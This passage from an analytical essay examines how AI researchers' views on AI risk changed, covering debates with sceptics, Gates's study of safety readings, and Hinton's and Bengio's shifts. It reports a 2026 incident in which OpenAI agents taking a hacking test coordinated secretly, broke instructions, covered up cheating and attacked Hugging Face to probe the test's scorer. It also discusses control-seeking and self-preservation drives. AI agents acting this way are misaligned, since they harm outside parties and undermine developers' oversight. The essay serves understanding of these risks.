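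But researchers can test the claim without seeing the data by giving a model problems that nobody has solved, since the correct solutions can't have been in the training set. Even LeCun now accepts that AI can go beyond existing human knowledge in mathematics and software, so OpenAI's claim has held up in at least those two fields. Hanna and Bender could reply that proofs and programs are unusually easy to check, and that success with them doesn't show that a model understands what it writes. That may be true, but they had also denied that these systems can reason at all. *"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of their book, criticizes it for describing AI as it was in 2020.

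Hanna and Bender also called it a "fantasy" that all-powerful machines might go rogue. No machine is all-powerful, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from it. The Breakthrough Journal essay, which is sceptical of doom, finds little evidence that those agents acted of their own volition. But it accepts that they communicated secretly, violated instructions and covered up cheating, and it adds that software need not be self-aware "to do terrible damage". This answers part of DAIR's complaint about imaginary digital minds, because people who stop describing software as a mind, as DAIR recommends, still have to deal with what it does.

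The GPT-4 story and OpenAI's claim about new problems don't show how often warnings are exaggerated. To find out, someone would have to list the dated claims that companies and safety researchers made in, say, 2023, along with the dismissals, and compare both with what happened.

### Shared causes and remedies

Safety researchers commonly reply that there is no need to choose between present and future harms. Gilardi agrees, and says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the debate "shouldn’t be ‘either-or.’" *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that harms from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, if recommendation software spread so many false stories that half a country stopped believing its health officials, people would suffer immediately,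 and the next pandemic would also be deadlier.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the gradual version "accumulative risk", a slow erosion of society's ability to withstand shocks. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of chatbots speeding up the decline of journalism by answering questions about the news without sending readers to news sites. They reject most arguments about superintelligence, but they think policymakers are drastically underinvesting in protection against AI risks.

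The two camps have also moved closer on the causes of harm. In 2023, DAIR complained that the Future of Life Institute had said nothing about the concentration of power. In March 2026, the institute published a coalition statement that warned against replacing people in ever more roles and "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions".

Some remedies would serve both sides. DAIR wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and model designs, and hold them responsible for what their products do. Outside researchers could use that information to look for racial bias in a hiring system, or to check whether GPT-4's training data had included its exam questions. Liability would give companies a reason to prevent both wrongful arrests and runaway agents.

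The overlap has limits. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, warns in Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* that people who build regulation around "a future fantasy" give up the hard work of governing existing technology. A halt to training larger models would not help a man whom police arrested because existing software misidentified his face. Since a ban on face recognition would not help anyone find out whether a new model hides its faults from testers, legislators with time for only one of these bills would still have to choose between the two problems.

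## What has changed researchers' minds?

Some researchers who once gave AI risk little weight now warn about it in public, and a few have explained why. A good argument, an accident, or AI systems that did more than they expected might have changed their minds. If researchers are sceptical mainly because they don't know the technical case for concern, hearing it should make the most difference.

### Which texts researchers prefer

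About half of the researchers Vael Gates interviewed in 2022 later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, while Field's five-minute passages had no clear effect. Neither result shows which arguments researchers find convincing. Gates and a colleague studied that question in a separate pilot, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022). They contacted randomly selected researchers who had published at three big machine-learning conferences in 2021, and about 28 of them worked through three and a half hours of introductory material on AI safety. These readers rated each text from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

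The eight texts included Russell's *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a talk by Paul Christiano on alignment research, and a talk by Gates about the interviews. The other five were by the machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt, Sam Bowman and John Schulman, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy.

| Overall rank | Author | Subject | Session in which people read it |
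|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steinhardt | Ways of thinking about future AI systems | 2 |
| 2 | Gates | What AI researchers think of the arguments | 6 |
| 3 | Bowman | Why language researchers should engage with safety | 1 |
| 4 | Schulman | Common arguments about alignment | 7 |
| 5 | Russell | Short overview of the problem | 1 |
| 6 | Christiano | Directions in alignment research | 5 |
| 7 | Cotra | How deep learning could produce misaligned systems | 4 |
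| 8 | Carlsmith | Why power-seeking AI is an existential risk | 3 |

Gates and the colleague concluded that researchers prefer technical texts written for people like them, usually by their peers, to philosophical ones. In their written comments, readers asked for empirical evidence and the views of AI researchers, and disliked philosophy, speculation, and an emphasis on fear or existential risk. Cotra and Carlsmith are popular with effective altruists, who might well have picked their texts to persuade a sceptical colleague.

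Two of the eight results don't fit the preference for peers. Christiano, a machine-learning researcher, came sixth, and Gates, who isn't one, came second. The subject of each text may explain the ranking better. LessWrong commenters on Gates's study pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that the unpopular texts by Cotra and Carlsmith might be the most direct about that risk. Researchers may have preferred the texts that made more modest claims. The exception is again Gates's talk, which covers alignment and existential risk, but does so by reporting what other researchers said about them, including their objections.

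Everyone read the texts in the same order, which could also have affected the scores. The three lowest-scoring texts came one after another in the middle. Tiredness alone can't explain this, since the two later texts did better. But Carlsmith's talk was the first long argument for existential risk, and readers who disliked it may have been less patient with the next two.

The gap between the two best-liked texts is also small. Steinhardt's posts received an average liking rating of 5.7 and Gates's talk 5.4, each with a standard error of 0.2. A commenter on Gates's study calculated that a gap at least this large would appear about 29% of the time if researchers in general liked the two equally. That calculation treats the ratings as coming from different people, although the same people rated both texts. A paired comparison would be more sensitive, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between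 each reader's two ratings, the gap would be only 1.5 standard errors.

The study's main weakness is that it didn't measure how far each text changed readers' minds. A researcher can enjoy an essay and agree with all of it, yet be unaffected by it. Readers also knew who had written each text, so the study can't separate the effect of the argument from that of the author's reputation. One commenter thought that many of these researchers already knew the basic ideas about safety and didn't accept them. The commenter had only skimmed the roughly 60 pages of written answers, but this is a fair objection to treating the whole problem as one of presentation.

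Gates also used the data from *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (2023) to try to predict which researchers would become interested, mostly without success. Neither how soon researchers expected human-level AI nor what they thought of the arguments predicted whether the interview would have a lasting effect or lead to new action at work. Age and working in academia rather than industry made little difference to whether they accepted the arguments. Those who rejected the arguments had published less influential work on average, by a standard citation-based measure.

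The best predictor of a lasting effect was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something (a correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). Both answers are the same person's account of the same conversation, which makes the correlation less impressive. People who remembered telling Gates they had changed their mind may have wanted to be consistent five months later.

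Gates observed that researchers asked about working on alignment seemed to think they were being asked whether their job left them free to take on a related project close to their existing work. Someone may therefore accept the argument but do nothing because they can't see a research problem that suits them, which looks much like dismissal to a colleague.

### Hinton and the joke

Geoffrey Hinton had thought about whether people could control a very intelligent machine long before he began to warn about the danger. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes a conversation after a meeting at the Royal Society, in which Hinton told Bostrom that he expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and thought governments would use it to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he still did the research, Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but "the truth is that the prospect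 of discovery is too sweet". The reporter asked him whether people could control an AI, and he answered that less intelligent things do not have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones.

So in 2015 Hinton already doubted that people could stay in control. What he didn't believe was that the problem would arise soon.

Geoffrey Hinton explained his change of mind at a conference in May 2023, just after leaving Google. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain. But models such as GPT-4 were starting to show common-sense reasoning, and they held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, with far fewer connections than a brain. He was also struck by how quickly copies of a model can share what they learn, whereas a person who knows quantum mechanics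 has to teach it slowly to someone else.

Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke* links Hinton's change of mind to a specific moment, when Google's language model PaLM showed it could explain why a joke was funny. In an earlier University of Toronto article, *U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*, he had predicted that AI would eventually surpass the human brain but that getting jokes could take time. PaLM's explanation mattered because understanding jokes was one of the abilities he had used to judge how far away human-level AI was, and a machine had managed it much earlier than he expected.

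Hinton then used an argument that safety researchers had been making for fifteen years. He told the conference that a system able to create its own subgoals would quickly realise that "getting more control is a very good subgoal", because control helps with everything else. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, though he didn't use the term there.

He gave a second reason in Galanos and Hinton (2024), an interview about the history of AI at the University of Edinburgh. He argued that engineers who build an intelligent robot for the real world will want it not to damage itself, so they will have to give it some sense of self-preservation. He called this the start of "a slippery path" to the robot having desires of its own. LeCun says engineers have no reason to build such drives, and this argument gives them one. It doesn't show that the drive would extend to resisting an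 off switch, since a robot can avoid stairs and still let people turn it off.

It is hard to tell how much of the safety literature Hinton had read. In the same interview he repeats his doctoral supervisor's saying that "reading rots the mind", and says he likes to work on a problem before finding out how others have solved it. In neuroscience he seldom reads the original papers and instead asks a friend who has read everything. If he treated AI safety the same way, a survey like Field's might have found that he had never heard of scalable oversight, even though he already doubted in 2015 that people could control a more intelligent machine. By December 2024 he was telling reporters he wished he had thought about safety earlier, according to CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner*.

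### Bengio and the preprint

Yoshua Bengio's case is clearer because he describes what he had read. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he recalls reading and evaluating a preprint of Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). He understood the argument about misalignment "intellectually" and thought existential concerns deserved attention, but only in a distant future. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. He also expected it to work quite differently from current systems, so he found it hard to see how anyone could design safety mechanisms for it yet. He was glad that some people studied safety, but he continued his own research.

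When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was impressed anyway. GPT-4 was then noticeably better at deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to give neural networks. He thought its designers had probably changed little except the amount of computing power and data. He had also been working for more than two years on a method that might close the rest of the gap. His estimate of the time until human-level AI dropped to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

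Bengio started reading more about AI safety only after he had met the argument and then seen what AI could do. He concluded from his reading that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable. If Krueger's explanation were enough, Russell's book should have had more effect on its own. Ignorance still played some part, since Bengio knew much less about the subject in 2019 than he did four years later. But he had no reason to learn more while he thought the problem would not arise this century.

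A simple calculation shows how a change in timing can turn a relaxed researcher into a worried one without any new argument about safety. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if human-level AI arrives, and a 5% chance that it arrives within twenty years. Her estimate of a catastrophe from AI arriving in that period is

0.05 × 0.20 = 1%.

If she sees a new model and comes to believe that AI is 90% likely to arrive within twenty years, her estimate of the risk becomes 0.90 × 0.20 = 18%. A colleague who thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand if AI arrives would go from 0.005% to 0.09% after seeing the same model and making the same change to his forecast, so he would have no reason to change what he works on.

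Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, holds views closer to that colleague's. Hinton told Galanos that LeCun thinks people will be able to make superintelligent AI do what they want because they built it. In July 2024 Bengio wrote that he and LeCun, whom he calls a friend, had debated the subject many times and still had very different views on some of these issues. New capabilities alone were unlikely to persuade someone who disagrees about whether people can control AI.

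In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 in the year before October 2023, yet the share who feared an extremely bad outcome fell. These results are compatible because the question about outcomes asks people to assume that such machines exist. Somebody who changed their mind only about timing, as Bengio largely did at first, would have given the same answer to that question both times.

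Bengio thinks more than evidence changed his mind. In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he didn't take the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild. In the 2023 essay he says it is painful to suspect that your life's work may be destructive, and that people will look for reassuring arguments to avoid the thought. He told TIME, in *Yoshua Bengio*, that it was like learning you had been building a bomb. These passages support Russell's view that AI researchers resist the idea that success could be harmful. But they are one man's memories of his own motives, and Bengio warns that people on both sides, including him, may be biased.

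Bengio's account mentions the press, but not as the cause of his earlier calm. He wrote the essay partly to correct a May 2023 BBC headline that said he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never told anyone that. A commenter on *Yoshua Bengio How Rogue AIs May Arise* remembers asking him about the danger years earlier. In the commenter's telling, Bengio jokingly asked whether the commenter was a journalist, then said that current AI was very far from such concerns. If this vague recollection from an internet forum is accurate, he associated the question with reporters, but the reason he gave for not worrying was about timing.

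### The attack on Hugging Face

Until 2026, researchers who worried about AI agents escaping control had to rely mostly on laboratory tests and arguments. On 16 July that year, Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data, disclosed that it had been attacked on 11–13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that a large group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

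The agents had been taking a test of their hacking skill, and their developers meant them to work separately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation* of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

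Researchers who doubted the technical case could not easily ignore that the agents had pursued the score by means their developers hadn't intended, or that OpenAI didn't connect its own agents to the attack until a week after it ended. Neither fact depended on the agents wanting power or survival, so sceptics who rejected only the claim that AI agents would want these things could accept everything METR reported and keep their position.

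Narayanan and Kapoor changed their views the most among the well-known sceptics who commented. In September 2026 they conceded that they had trusted companies too much and neglected the risks of unreleased systems. But they kept their framework, so the attack changed what they want companies to do more than it changed their view of superintelligence.

LeCun did not change his mind. In Seoul on 12 October, he dismissed the idea of AI ruling humanity as science fiction and argued against slowing AI development. In September, Marcus still disagreed with Jacob Coxon about timing.

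Many of the people who sounded most alarmed that autumn had been worried for years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. He had been first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* ten years earlier, so he already knew about the problem, though the attack may have persuaded him that it was urgent. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier. According to ETV Bharat, Mark Zuckerberg implied on 15 September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns.

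All of these people run or advise companies, or have argued about AI in public for years. They have reputations and positions to defend, so they are slow to change sides and careful about how they describe it when they do. Newspapers would not report on a doctoral student who read METR's account in August and quietly became worried.

### The employees' letter

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies have signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". This is much better evidence of how widespread concern is inside the industry than a few resignations. Signing may be risky, since a former OpenAI employee described how closely the company reviewed what its staff published about AI's downsides.

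The letter is weaker evidence that anyone changed their mind. A signature doesn't show when someone became worried, and the companies employ many safety researchers who took their jobs because they were already worried. Also, not everyone who works at an AI company does research. To estimate the attack's effect using the letter, we would need to know how many signatories would have refused to sign it in June.

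Company employees may also have seen things that academics have not. They can use models before the public does, and some will have watched an agent misbehave in a test that their employer never described in detail. But they may also be used to alarming talk because they hear it every day at work. The data on whether people in industry worry more are mixed. Gates used, but did not check, a breakdown of the 2022 AI Impacts answers in which they worried more. In Gates's own interviews, they were about as likely as academics to accept the arguments.

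Researchers who publicly change their minds are a poor guide to the wider field for a similar reason. Hinton and Bengio became famous examples because they pioneered deep learning and then became afraid. Researchers who become calmer after studying the arguments are less likely to resign over it or attract press coverage, but a fifth of the self-described experts at the Harvard event did lower their estimate of the risk.

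The largest survey, by AI Impacts, can't show whether the attack changed researchers' minds, because they answered it in December 2024, nineteen months before the attack. Its results were published in September 2026, when the attack was being widely discussed. Cybernews ran its survey after the attack, but it was small and had no earlier round to compare with.

AI Impacts could measure the change by putting the same questions to the same people again. Suppose 400 of them reply. Sixty who used to put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment below 10% now give at least 10%, and thirty have moved the other way. The share giving at least 10% has risen by

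(60 − 30) / 400 = 7.5 percentage points,

with a standard error of about 2.3 points. Two separate samples of 400 would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the same rise would only just stand out from chance. The team could then ask the ninety people who had moved whether they had read something, used a new model or followed the news about Hugging Face.
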